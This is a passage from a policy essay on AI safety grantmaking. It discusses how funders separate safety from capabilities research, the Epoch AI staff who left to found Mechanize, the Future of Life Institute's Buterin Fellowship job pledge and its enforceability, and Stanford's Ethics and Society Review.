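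The first stage costs the funder little and lets it read the governance plan before committing to the large grant. If the plan is poor, the funder can keep the £18 million without having to prove anything or recover any money. After the large grant begins, the funder again depends on reports and inspections, unless it divides that money into stages too. Small teams have to spend months on plans that most of them will never carry out, and some good researchers won't bother.

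### Can anyone tell safety work from capabilities work?

A funder can also exclude capabilities work from its grants. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* support research on existential safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes such as human extinction. "Increasing the general competence of AI systems" does not automatically count, but it can if the researcher has a coherent plan for using it to reduce existential risk.

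The US National Science Foundation took a different approach in its 2023 call for research on safe learning-enabled systems, issued with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures (NSF, 2023). Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. The call excluded proposals that make systems safer mainly as "a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics" unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. For instance, a researcher could not argue that a more accurate model is safer because it makes fewer mistakes.

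Reviewers apply such definitions before the award, so they are a form of screening. If a student drifts into capabilities work in the second year, a supervisor or programme officer may notice from the student's papers, and the funder will most likely respond by not renewing the funding.

One objection is that safety and capabilities overlap too much for any definition to separate them. The table shows how the two texts would apply to four projects. Neither funder has ruled on these cases, so the answers are only an interpretation of the wording.

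| Project | Future of Life Institute | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a chatbot's scores on general exams | Out, without a plan to reduce existential risk | Out |
| Make a self-driving car reliable in unusual weather | Out, without such a plan | In |
| Train models on people's ratings (RLHF), as in 2017 | Probably in, since Christiano had a plan | Probably in, since ratings can cover safety |
| Write a research-level mathematics benchmark | Doubtful | Probably out, since it makes nothing safer |

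The objection is right about the disputed cases. Both definitions exclude the exam project, which is the easy case, but they would probably allow RLHF, the most disputed example in the field. They would also make it hard to fund FrontierMath, which many people concerned about AI risk wanted to exist.

A rough definition of safety research may still be useful. Suppose that 5 of every 100 proposals are capabilities work with a paragraph about safety added, and the other 95 are real safety research. If research aimed at capabilities advances them ten times as much as research that does so incidentally, as the ARC Evals researcher guessed, the five contribute 50 units of capabilities progress and the rest contribute 95. A definition that excludes only the five removes about a third of that progress and takes each reviewer a few minutes to apply.

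That estimate assumes that spillover is spread fairly evenly over the 95. If one of them speeds up AI as much as RLHF did, it could outweigh everything the definition kept out. Applicants can also learn to word their proposals to pass. The Future of Life Institute's exception for a "coherent plan" is easier to exploit than NSF's exclusion, because an applicant can write a plausible plan in an afternoon, while NSF's rule requires them to explain how the work makes a system safer other than by making it better at its job. A funder could use both tests and send the few proposals that pass only one to someone who knows what AI companies would do with the results.

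## Staff who leave to build AI: Epoch AI and Mechanize

A licence that can restrict what a company does with a benchmark does not restrict the people who wrote the benchmark. When they resign, they keep the skills, contacts and reputation that a grant helped them build. Epoch AI's funders faced this problem in April 2025, three months after the dispute over FrontierMath. Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch co-founder, left with two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, to start Mechanize, a company that makes environments for training AI to do human jobs.

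In an online argument, critics estimated Open Philanthropy's total support for Epoch at about $9 million. The $4.1 million general support grant of April 2024 would account for almost half of that.

### From Epoch to Google DeepMind

Mechanize sells the leading AI companies what it describes as simulated workplaces. In one, a model might have to add a feature to a program or find a bug, and the AI company uses the model's grades as rewards in training. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* quoted Besiroglu as saying, "Our goal is to fully automate work." He measured the market as the total of everyone's wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and more than $60 trillion worldwide.

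*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that the reaction to the company's launch was mostly hostile. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was more polite than most. *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (Arab Times) quotes his response, "huge respect for the founders' work at Epoch, but sad to see this".

The critics grew more worried when Mechanize chose software engineering as its first target, because AI that writes good software can also help to build better AI. Barnett replied that he did not expect this to become a runaway loop. He thought programming was a sensible place to start because it accounted for a large and growing share of white-collar wages. He said he would probably favour the work even if he expected such a loop, since he wants faster AI in general.

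Mechanize did well, which some people had not expected. They thought the alarm was overdone because very ambitious AI start-ups usually fail, and that was a reasonable view in 2025. In April 2026 the company raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. Its investors included Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman from OpenAI in 2023. In May it released a test that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch.

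By August, Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. That is over $40 million per employee. Under the terms being discussed, Mechanize would keep its technology, and Google would get a non-exclusive licence and hire some of the staff, according to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026).

Google completed a deal by September, though the final price is unconfirmed. 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, says Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August and that more than ten Mechanize engineers had moved there too. Most of these engineers work on mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training and its final tuning. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive. Within 17 months, Besiroglu, who had co-founded a research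 group supported by safety donors, was working at a frontier AI company alongside a team he had assembled to make models better at programming.

### The charge and Barnett's answers

One well-known member of the effective altruism movement publicly called Barnett a "sellout and traitor". A calmer critic explained the accusation on a forum the movement uses. Donors had paid for research on AI trends to make AI safer, and Barnett was now allegedly using the results to speed AI up.

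Barnett answered that Mechanize was an entirely new company with its own investors and had received no grant money. He said it did not plan on "meaningfully making use of" benchmarks, datasets or tools from the founders' earlier jobs. He thought it absurd that donors to a former employer should have a permanent claim on anyone's career. As far as he knew, the grant that had supported him at Epoch included nothing about slowing AI down.

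Nobody produced evidence that contradicted any of this. If Barnett is right about the money, none of it was misused in a way that tax rules or an ordinary repayment clause would catch. His point about the grant's terms also fits the public information, since the $4.1 million was for general support. It is also unclear whether Open Philanthropy wanted to slow AI down. Chris Leong, one of the more careful critics, thought it had wanted to understand AI progress without accidentally adding to it.

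Barnett's answer about tools is less complete. Leong pointed out that "meaningfully" can be read broadly, and Barnett took this as an accusation of bad faith. He complained that people kept treating the charge as credible after he had denied it. But most of Epoch's work is public, so Mechanize could have used much of it without taking anything from Epoch. Oliver Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks, which would matter mainly for the private ones.

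Experience was probably the more valuable thing the founders took. A benchmark and a training environment have the same basic parts, a task and a way of marking the answer, so people who have spent years studying which tasks AI models fail should have a good idea of which environments AI companies will buy. One critic revised the charge along these lines, arguing that Barnett must have used his knowledge of AI trends when he decided that such a company would be profitable. That is very likely true, but a funder could hardly have written a grant term against it, because researchers can't return what they have learned the way they can return a dataset.

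### Was Epoch a safety organisation?

Some of the anger came from people who had assumed Epoch shared their worries. Epoch had raised money on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 and was still advertising jobs there in December 2024. Others had always seen Epoch as a group trying to find out what was happening in AI, not as a safety organisation.

The founders had been open about their opinions. Barnett had publicly disputed the usual arguments about AI risk for years, and one listener thought that he and Erdil came close to mocking those arguments in a long debate that Epoch recorded. Another commenter concluded that if Epoch's funders were worried about its employees' views, the funders were partly responsible for asking about them or demanding some kind of guarantee.

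Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, explained his own position in the discussion. He had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He said he tried to be open about this, but he had changed his mind often, and announcing every change took time. On balance, he now supported faster AI development. He was not very worried about AI violently seizing power, but he worried that it would concentrate power or gradually leave people with little influence.

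Sevilla also gave a personal reason, which was that some of his older relatives might benefit greatly if AI transformed the economy in 10 years instead of 20. He said he would not wait 100 years to cut the risk of AI turning out badly from 15 per cent to 1 per cent, because by then everyone he knew would probably be dead, but he would seriously consider it if the wait cut the risk a hundredfold.

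Sevilla said that these were his own views and that Epoch's staff held a range of them, which he thought helped Epoch work out what would happen. He noted that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read warnings about very rapid AI progress, rely heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagrees with them. That is decent evidence that Epoch's research is useful to people who reject its director's conclusions. Sevilla did not join Mechanize, and said he had passed up chances to work at major AI companies because he thought Epoch did more good.

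Sevilla's account shows a problem with screening grantees by their beliefs. A funder that interviewed him when Epoch began would have met someone who wanted to learn about AI risk. He later changed his mind, partly because of the research. A funder that wants honest research has to accept that it may change the researchers' minds.

### Hiring people who disagree

Leong argued for more careful hiring. Forecasters need colleagues with different views to correct one another's biases, and they need people in the field to talk to them freely. This works only if those who are less worried about AI do not later use what they learn to profit from speeding it up. When three people from one organisation do so, others become less willing to hire sceptics or share information with them. Leong called this "burning of the commons", because the founders benefited by damaging trust that others relied on.

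Leong therefore concluded that an employer should consider more than how well someone will do the job. A post at a respected organisation gives a person influence for years, so the employer should ask whether it wants to empower that person. Leong did not think this had to be someone worried about AI. A diligent, honest, wise and responsible person might be worth empowering even with opposite views, but agreement about goals mattered more for people without those qualities.

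A critic replied that Epoch could not both welcome a wide range of opinion and make sure that nobody left to build AI, because people who think AI is safe will see nothing wrong with an AI company. If Epoch hired only people who expected powerful AI soon and feared it, the critic argued, its forecasts would reflect the opinions it had hired for. One of Mechanize's founders had said in an Epoch video that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) was 30 to 40 years away. The critic, who didn't share the more common view that it was close, was glad to hear that estimate from somebody at Epoch.

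Someone else pointed out that this conflates beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive with beliefs about how dangerous it is. A person can think powerful AI is decades away and still think it dangerous, or be unsure about the date and want to go slowly anyway. An employer could therefore ask only about danger. This only partly helps, because the two beliefs tend to go together.

Suppose 100 good forecasters apply for jobs, and 50 of them expect AI to transform the economy within ten years, while the other 50 expect this later. The employer hires only those who think AI is very dangerous, who make up 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. The employer never asked about dates, but 80 per cent of its staff expect the transformation within ten years, compared with 50 per cent of applicants. Readers will take this agreement among experts as evidence about AI, though it mostly reflects how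 the staff were hired.

A funder that rejected sceptics of AI risk would have avoided Mechanize. But it could still have funded people who worry about the risk and then decide to build AI themselves. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI did this, and they have done far more than Mechanize to advance AI.

Hiring rules would also have missed Besiroglu, because he was a co-founder of Epoch AI. Only the donors were in a position to screen him.

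### Free opinions and limits on conduct

Leong proposed letting researchers believe what they like about AI, but agreeing in advance on what they may do with their position. Epoch could hire somebody who thought the danger was exaggerated, provided they accepted that a forecasting group should be cautious about its affiliations. Social norms would be the main means of enforcing this, perhaps along with a contract. Leong compared this to journalism, where reporters disagree about politics but all accept that they must not take bribes from the people they cover.

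The critic objected that a contract barring forecasters from founding AI companies would be onerous and probably illegal (the law on such terms varies widely between places), and that few people would sign it. The critic added that a social norm against such companies already existed and had not stopped Mechanize, and that a norm strong enough to stop another such company would also drive away the dissenters Epoch needed.

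The comparison with bribery fails for a related reason. A conservative reporter gives up no more by refusing bribes than a liberal one does, but a sceptic gives up much more than a worried researcher by promising not to speed up AI. Barnett would have had to give up both a lot of money and something he thought would save lives. So a rule about conduct still selects for belief, though less strongly than a test of belief does. Suppose 45 of the 50 forecasters who expect AI soon would sign such a promise, and 25 of the 50 who expect it later. About 64 per cent of the signers would then expect AI soon, which is much closer to the 50 per cent among all the forecasters than the 80 per cent in the earlier example was.

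An organisation could correct for the remaining bias by giving more weight to the minority's forecasts, as pollsters do with groups that rarely answer the phone. But this would not recover the arguments of the 25 who refused to sign, who are probably the most confident that speeding up AI is good.

A limit on later jobs might also make some forecasts more honest. One commenter observed that optimists about AI can easily find lucrative work that depends on their not changing their minds. A forecaster who hopes to raise money from AI investors next year has an incentive, perhaps unconscious, to conclude that AI is both safe and profitable. That incentive is weaker if the money is two years away. A forecaster who depends on safety donors has the opposite incentive.

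Narrower rules would drive away fewer sceptics. A grant agreement could require everyone at Epoch, including its founders, to disclose when they begin talking to investors about an AI company. From then on, they would not receive unpublished results or sit in on confidential conversations, and they would keep what they already knew private, even after leaving. People who favour faster AI could accept these terms without giving up their plans. It is unclear when Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett began planning Mechanize, but if they were still at Epoch, the rule would have applied to all three, and they could still have started the company. People who talk to Epoch would have known that what they said in confidence would not end up in a product.

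Epoch might not have wanted to enforce such a rule. It reposted Mechanize's launch announcement and wished the founders well, and its director favoured faster AI. A funder that cares about the rule should therefore keep its own right to enforce it, or at least to be told about breaches.

### What happened to trust and money

Leong expected the affair to make it harder for Epoch to raise money, since the case that it did more good than harm was now weaker. But its largest donor, Coefficient Giving, recently recommended $68 million over three years, several times what critics said Epoch had received before the three left. The funder may have decided that good forecasts are worth the occasional departure, which is sensible if departures are rare.

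Neither Epoch nor Coefficient Giving appears to have announced any new rule about what staff may do after they leave. The clearest change is in how Epoch describes itself. After Sevilla's 2025 statement of neutrality on AI progress, a donor can't reasonably claim to have mistaken Epoch for a campaign to slow AI down. That is fairer to donors and employees, but staff are still as free to leave and start an AI company as Mechanize's founders were.

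The damage to information sharing is harder to see. AI companies still work with Epoch, and OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-5.4 in 2026. Safety researchers with unpublished ideas that might improve models have more reason to be careful about what they tell Epoch, but outsiders would have no way of knowing if they now tell it less.

### Returning the money

One commenter wondered whether an organisation whose views change should offer to return unspent money or pass it to another charity. In February 2023, Epoch was raising money to cover its work until September 2025, so in 2025 it might still have been spending donations that people gave when its leaders were more worried about AI. The commenter compared this to a progressive campaign group that moves towards the centre, arguing that such a group should not use progressives' money to promote its new position. The commenter acknowledged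 that the comparison is weakened by the fact that Epoch's donors had paid for forecasts and data, and received them.

Another participant asked how far such a duty would extend. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, had recently shifted its focus to AI, and the participant asked whether it owed refunds to donors who cared more about other causes.

A refund would have had little effect on Mechanize, because Epoch would have owed it rather than the three founders. If Epoch had raised all the money in February 2023 and spent it evenly until September 2025, less than a fifth would have been left when the founders resigned. Even if they had been liable for the whole $9 million, the sum would have been well under 1 per cent of what Google was reportedly prepared to pay.

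It could also make the research worse. If Sevilla had known that saying he was less worried than before would cost Epoch part of its budget, he would have had a strong reason not to say it. Donors would have learned less about their grantees' views, and forecasts might have leaned towards whatever kept the funding. Tying a refund to what an organisation does would be safer. For example, if Epoch stopped publishing its data and began selling it to one AI company, a donor could point to the change without asking what anyone believed.

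### Shorter grants

The same commenter thought the affair was also relevant to how long grants should last. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major source of effective altruist funding, collapsed in 2022, many people wanted charities to hold enough money to survive losing a donor. Short grants make planning hard and give funders a great deal of power. But organisations that work on AI may drift faster than a malaria charity, because the subject changes quickly.

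With yearly grants, Open Philanthropy could have reviewed Epoch again in 2024, asked its leaders about their current views, and stopped funding it without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. But it would have had no leverage over Besiroglu, Erdil or Barnett, who were leaving anyway. Shorter grants may even encourage people to leave, since forecasters who don't know whether they will be paid next year have more reason to consider a job at an AI company. Coefficient Giving's recent three-year recommendation suggests that it values stability more than being able to stop funding easily.

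### Rules for former officials

Barnett had objected to a permanent duty to past donors. A commenter answered that a duty lasting a year or two would serve critics just as well. Governments impose such temporary limits on former officials, partly to prevent abuse and partly because even the appearance of abuse reduces public trust.

The commenter imagined a young lawyer who spends several years at an environmental group called Treehuggers, learning the trade at its expense, and then goes straight to a well-paid job at Big Timber. Most people would think badly of that lawyer, whether or not the contract said anything about it. The commenter would probably still not have blamed Barnett, because Treehuggers and Big Timber are on opposite sides, whereas Epoch's staff did not agree that faster AI was bad.

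Under American rules, a former federal official may never represent someone else before the government on a specific dispute or contract that the official worked on. Senior officials also may not lobby their old department for a year after leaving. Both groups can usually take jobs in the industry they used to regulate if they avoid these contacts. Under a stricter rule for large contracts, an official who played a leading part in awarding a company more than $10 million may not take pay from it for a year.

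Similar rules at Epoch would have done little to stop Mechanize. OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath, so anyone who negotiated that deal might have had to wait a year before selling to OpenAI. The wait would probably have applied to Besiroglu, but less clearly to Erdil or Barnett. All three could have sold environments to Google immediately after leaving.

A broader rule could have barred the founders from selling training products to any frontier AI company for a fixed time. A one-year ban would have ended in April 2026, just as Mechanize raised its $9.1 million and four months before news of the Google talks. A two-year ban would have lasted until April 2027 and covered Mechanize's whole history so far, unless the founders had refused to sign and left Epoch earlier. A short ban may achieve more in AI than in government, because knowledge of what current models can't do goes out of date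 within months, though general skill at designing tasks lasts longer.

The commenter also suggested borrowing the standard of proof. If the new business closely resembles the old job, observers could presume that the move looks improper until the person who left shows otherwise. Barnett would then have had to explain what "meaningfully" meant, perhaps by listing the Epoch material that Mechanize would and would not use. That would not have been hard, and it might have cleared him, but no one could have made him do it. The commenter acknowledged that a government can put its rules into law, while the AI safety community can generally only criticise. Criticism did not keep investors or Google away from Mechanize.

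## A pledge about later jobs: the Buterin Fellowships

Researchers who accept a Buterin Fellowship from the Future of Life Institute agree to give half their pay to charity if they join a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic soon afterwards. No funder had asked Mechanize's founders for a promise about their next job.

### The money and the promise

The fellowships began in 2021 and support research that meets the Future of Life Institute's definition of existential safety research. A doctoral fellow gets five years of tuition and fees, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 for costs such as travel and computing. Postdocs get $80,000 a year and the same $10,000 fund, according to the institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*. Postdoctoral funding lasts up to three years, according to University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral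 Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*.

In return, each fellow confirms that they know the institute's view that moving from the fellowship to certain companies, "even on a safety team", is "a net negative for humanity". These companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and are "not pushing for strong binding AI regulation". The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A fellow who takes a job at such a company within two years of completing the fellowship agrees to donate half of their gross compensation each month, including half of any stock options or bonuses, to a charity that the fellow and the institute agree on.

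It is unclear when the institute introduced the pledge. The detailed call that mmfli posted for the rounds that closed in November 2023 and January 2024 did not mention one. By the round that closed in November 2025, the pledge was a condition of the award. It therefore covers the three doctoral fellows in the class of 2026, and possibly the two in the class of 2025. A student who starts in 2026 and takes the full five years will finish in 2031 and remain within the two-year window until 2033, so the pledge may not be tested for years.

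The Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* pay the same as its technical doctoral fellowship, but their published terms include no pledge. AI companies also hire policy staff, so a governance fellow could join OpenAI right after finishing and keep all the fellowship money.

### Joining in month 23 or month 25

The two-year limit applies to when a fellow takes the job, and the pledge sets no end date for the payments. Taken literally, it requires a fellow who joins OpenAI in month 23 and stays for ten years to give away half of ten years' pay, while one who joins in month 25 owes nothing. The institute may have meant the payments to stop after the two years, in which case the fellow who joined in month 23 would owe half of about one month's pay.

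A hypothetical fellow earns $400,000 a year, with $250,000 in salary and $150,000 in shares that can be sold as soon as they are received. The fellow is single, has no deductions besides charitable gifts and pays tax under the US federal rules for 2026. Those rules let people deduct cash gifts to public charities up to 60 per cent of their income, except for the amount that makes up the first 0.5 per cent of income. Gifts don't reduce payroll taxes.

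| Each year | Joins in month 23 | Joins in month 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, including stock | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Gift to charity | $200,000 | $0 |
| Federal income tax | about $41,000 | about $103,000 |
| Payroll taxes | about $19,000 | about $19,000 |
| Left for the fellow | about $140,000 | about $278,000 |

The gift costs the fellow about $138,000 after tax, and the government covers the other $62,000. State tax would lower both final figures. The fellow gives away as much in one year as a doctoral fellow receives in stipend over five years.

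A fellow who cares about money would therefore wait two years before joining the company. At a nonprofit on $150,000, they would keep about $114,000 a year, $26,000 less than at the company under the pledge. They would lose $52,000 over the two years, but make it back within five months of joining the company on full pay. Read literally, then, the pledge works mostly as a two-year delay. If the payments stopped at the end of the two years, the fellow would be better off joining immediately, because they would keep more during that period and the same amount afterwards. Almost all of the pledge's deterrent effect comes from the missing end date, which may have been an oversight.

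The pledge is harder to apply to stock. Employees often can't give away options, and they may have to wait years to sell shares in a private company. A sensible reading is that the charity gets its half when the fellow can sell or transfer the shares. If a fellow with a $250,000 salary and $400,000 in shares had to pay half the shares' value in cash immediately, only $50,000 of the salary would be left before tax. Waiting can also reduce tax, because a fellow who donates shares held for more than a year can usually deduct their full market value without paying tax on the gain, although the deduction for such gifts is limited to 30 per cent of income each year.

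The payment also might not count as a gift. US tax law generally allows no deduction for a payment made in return for something of equal value, and the fellow would be paying to keep a promise made in return for years of funding. The fellow could argue that the funding came from the institute, while the payment goes to a different charity. If the tax authorities rejected that argument, the month-23 fellow would keep about $78,000 a year, slightly less than a postdoctoral fellow's stipend before tax.

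Several other terms are vague:

- A fellow might accept an offer in month 23 and start work in month 25, and it is unclear which date counts.
- A doctoral student who drops out to join Google DeepMind has arguably never completed the fellowship.
- Many doctoral students spend a summer at an AI company, and the pledge does not mention internships.
- If Anthropic began campaigning for strict regulation, a fellow could argue that it no longer met the description, and the institute could reply that it had listed Anthropic by name.

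The pledge also would probably not have covered Mechanize, which did not build frontier models itself.

### Would a court enforce it?

A contract needs an exchange and terms clear enough for a court to apply. The pledge has the exchange, because the institute provides money and the fellow agrees to a condition in return, but its terms are less clear. If the two never agree on a charity, a judge would have to decide whether either was being unreasonable, or might conclude that they had never settled an essential point. The public wording also includes no duty to report pay and no remedy for a breach, and it does not specify which state's or country's law applies. A longer grant agreement may fill these gaps. Universities may also be parties to such an agreement, since Albany's research office manages the application, but the fellow makes the pledge personally.

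California law matters most because many of the jobs are there. Since 1872 the state has voided contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. The rule is meant to leave people free to change jobs and employers free to hire them. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow restraints and struck down a term that barred an accountant from working for certain former clients for 18 months. Under a California statute in force since 2024, non-compete terms that the state voids are also unenforceable no matter where they were signed.

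The pledge does not forbid any job, and the institute could argue that putting a price on a job is different from banning it. California courts have not always accepted this argument. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), a company cancelled a retired employee's pension because he went to work for a competitor. The state Supreme Court held that the pension term was an invalid restraint, even though he was free to take the job. Giving up half of all future pay at the new employer would probably deter people more than losing a pension.

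A better argument for the institute is that it is not an employer protecting itself from competition. In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the same court applied a looser test to restraints in deals between businesses, asking whether they were reasonable. A charity's fellowship is neither a job nor a business deal, so it is hard to predict which test a judge would use.

Some states enforce conditions like this more readily. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a partnership to withhold money from former partners who competed with it, without reviewing whether the restriction was reasonable. That ruling would help a foundation that stopped paying its own money to a former grantee, but it is less clear that it would help one that claimed a share of the grantee's wages paid by someone else.

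A fellow could also argue that the payment is a penalty. Courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed sum for breaking a contract if it bears no reasonable relation to the loss that the parties could have expected. The institute's loss is very hard to price, since its complaint is about harm to humanity. The payment depends on the fellow's salary, so a fellow who joins a safety team for $800,000 owes twice as much as one who joins a capabilities team for $400,000.

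But the rule on penalties normally applies only when someone has broken a promise, and fellows never promise to stay away from AI companies. In *Blank v. Borden* (1974), a homeowner had agreed to pay an estate agent's commission if she took her house off the market. The California Supreme Court enforced the term because she had a real choice between leaving the house for sale and withdrawing it and paying. The institute could argue that a fellow choosing between jobs has a real choice too. Two of the three doctoral fellows in the class of 2026 are at Oxford, and English courts would ask whether a payment for a breach was out of all proportion to the institute's legitimate interests. Keeping researchers independent might well be a legitimate interest.

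The payments would be easier to defend in court if the institute capped them at what it had spent on the fellow, because a court could compare a $200,000 stipend plus tuition with the institute's loss. But the cap would weaken the incentive. A doctoral fellow earning $400,000 a year, whose stipend and tuition had each cost $200,000, would finish paying after two years.

The institute seems unlikely to sue a fellow who breaks the pledge. It would be suing a young researcher, perhaps one working on safety, and would first have to find out what that person earned and donated. It publishes fellows' names and can easily see where they work, but donations are private. The pledge probably depends on fellows wanting to keep their word, and on the field being small enough that others would hear if they didn't.

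### Safety teams and financial conflicts

The Future of Life Institute says it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". This is a reasonable aim, because a researcher who hopes for a job at OpenAI may hesitate to publish work that embarrasses the company. If the job would pay half as much, the researcher would have less to lose by publishing.

The pledge only partly achieves this. A fellow who joins a company keeps half the stock, so still gains when the company does well. The published terms also don't stop a fellow from owning shares in Google's or Meta's parent company during the doctorate. A rule aimed purely at conflicts of interest would probably deal with stock before salary, and would apply during the fellow's research.

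The institute's other reason is that it believes these jobs do harm, even on safety teams. Many people who fund or do safety research disagree. One Long-Term Future Fund manager tentatively described safety work at the big companies as "a good-to-great idea".

Joe Carlsmith defended such a move in detail in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team studying the risks of AI, and he left to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He thought Anthropic did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He also did not think this decided whether he should work there, because one person's work can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall.

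The pledge treats these two questions as one. A company may well speed up AI and weaken regulation, as the institute believes, while a researcher there finds a way to detect deception in its models. The institute also has to show that the research helps the company more than it helps everyone else before it can conclude that the researcher's job is harmful. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues this, partly on the grounds that techniques for inspecting and aligning models have spillover effects, and partly on the grounds that colleagues who hear about a dangerous ability may be inspired to build it. RLHF is an example of such spillover, but plenty of safety work, such as testing whether a model will sabotage its overseers, has less obvious commercial value.

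Carlsmith also considered the view that safety advocates should focus on restraining AI companies, which is easier to do from outside them. He agreed that restraint was extremely important, but thought that people also needed to learn how to make advanced systems safe, since much of the purpose of a slowdown would be to give them time to do so. He said insiders can also help with restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

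Working for a frontier AI company doesn't always keep people quiet. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic researcher who had warned publicly, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. The researcher wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But the researcher also said that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals, which suggests that worried employees have not had much power to slow them down.

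Carlsmith conceded more on money and talent. He recognised that a salary or stock could distort his judgement, and planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the stock lose value. He joined Anthropic even though he accepted that it may already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety. The pledge might do some good here even if Carlsmith is right about everything else, because it encourages new researchers to try universities, governments and nonprofits first. One critic of the companies argues that this loses little, since anyone a frontier AI company would hire can already do good research elsewhere.

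That depends on whether researchers need access to the companies' best models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes the academic David Krueger, who says many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on such models. But some employees report having little more access than academics do. If that is common, researchers who stay outside industry lose less than they fear.

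A funder that agrees with Carlsmith could exempt safety teams, but defining a safety team is as hard as separating safety research from capabilities research, and companies could choose job titles that qualify for the exemption. The institute avoids this problem by exempting no one. But a fellow who has already decided to join a company pays half on either team, so the pledge gives them no reason to choose safety over capabilities, and the higher-paid job still leaves them with more money.

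### Who signs, and who goes elsewhere

Students who are certain they will never work for an AI company give up nothing by signing the pledge. Those who think they might are more likely to look for other funding, and if they find it, they can join a company whenever they like. So even if no pledged fellow ever joined OpenAI, that would not show that the pledge had changed anyone's mind, because it might only have changed who applied.

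Beliefs also affect this choice. Fellows have to confirm only that they are "aware" of the institute's assessment, but the next sentence begins "I therefore agree", which makes the assessment the reason for the promise. A student who admires Anthropic's safety research may not want to sign a promise based on the opposite view. That student could be a useful critic of the institute's other fellows.

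The doctoral fellowship is partly for existing students who would not otherwise have funding for existential safety research. Because they have less choice, these students are the most likely to accept the condition and have the least power to negotiate it. The strongest applicants probably have alternatives. One reviewer of an earlier round found most of the applications outstanding and noticed that they came mainly from a handful of universities, where other funding is probably easiest to find.

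The companies also offer their own fellowships. Anthropic gives researchers four months of mentoring and about $15,000 a month for computing, more each month than the Buterin Fellowships' whole research fund. The stipend is $3,850 a week, according to *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026). Over four months that is about $67,000, well above a Buterin doctoral fellow's stipend for a year. Anthropic's fellowship doesn't pay for a doctorate, so some students will want both, and it is unclear whether four months at Anthropic would count as a job under the pledge.

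More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full time. The Future of Life Institute lists 17 technical doctoral fellows and four technical postdocs since 2022. Anthropic has therefore probably hired more safety researchers through its fellowship than the institute has funded through its two technical fellowships. Even if every Buterin fellow kept the pledge, it would make little difference to the companies.

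The institute's lists do not show whether the pledge has hurt recruitment. They contain eight doctoral fellows for 2022, two each for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and three for 2026. (An earlier list from the Future of Life Institute put one of the 2026 fellows under 2023.) The number of doctoral fellows fell sharply after the first class, before the call that mentioned no pledge, and has been fairly steady since. The postdoctoral list has one fellow for 2022, one for 2023, two for 2024 and none since, although another round closed in January 2026. The pledge would probably deter postdocs more than new doctoral students, because postdocs are closer to taking a company job. But the list may show no recent postdocs because the institute chose to appoint none or has not updated it.

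The number of awards also depends on the budget and on how selective the institute is. The number of applicants would be more useful, especially the number who turned down an offer after reading the pledge, but the institute does not appear to publish either figure. It doesn't seem to have published a count of past fellows' employers either. It says only that they have joined "leading institutions", and lists one, Zhijing Jin, as an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. The fellows who began before the pledge would make a natural comparison group. The pledge could change where fellows work if many of that group joined the five named companies within two years, but if hardly any did, it puts off applicants for very little benefit.

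The Future of Life Institute announced in *Fellowships* that none of the programmes would take applications in autumn 2026, including the governance fellowship, which has no pledge. The institute said it was pausing to reflect on the programme and reassess its direction, but gave no more specific reason and no date for reopening.

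## Risk review and penalties in university and government grants

Perhaps nobody will have reason to use the Buterin pledge until the 2030s, and AI safety funders have published little else about whether their screening or conditions work. Universities and governments have documented more. Stanford University requires some AI researchers to agree on safeguards before they receive their grants, and the US government threatens biologists and their employers with the loss of funding for years.

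### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

American universities have ethics boards to protect participants in experiments. Federal rules require these boards to ignore the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so they never review most AI research. In 2020 a group at Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review to fill that gap. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence agreed to withhold funding from the winners of its grant competitions until they had completed the review.

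Applicants submit a statement of a page or more with their proposal (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). The statement describes the risks to society, to particular groups and to other countries, and then the design decisions that will reduce those risks. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

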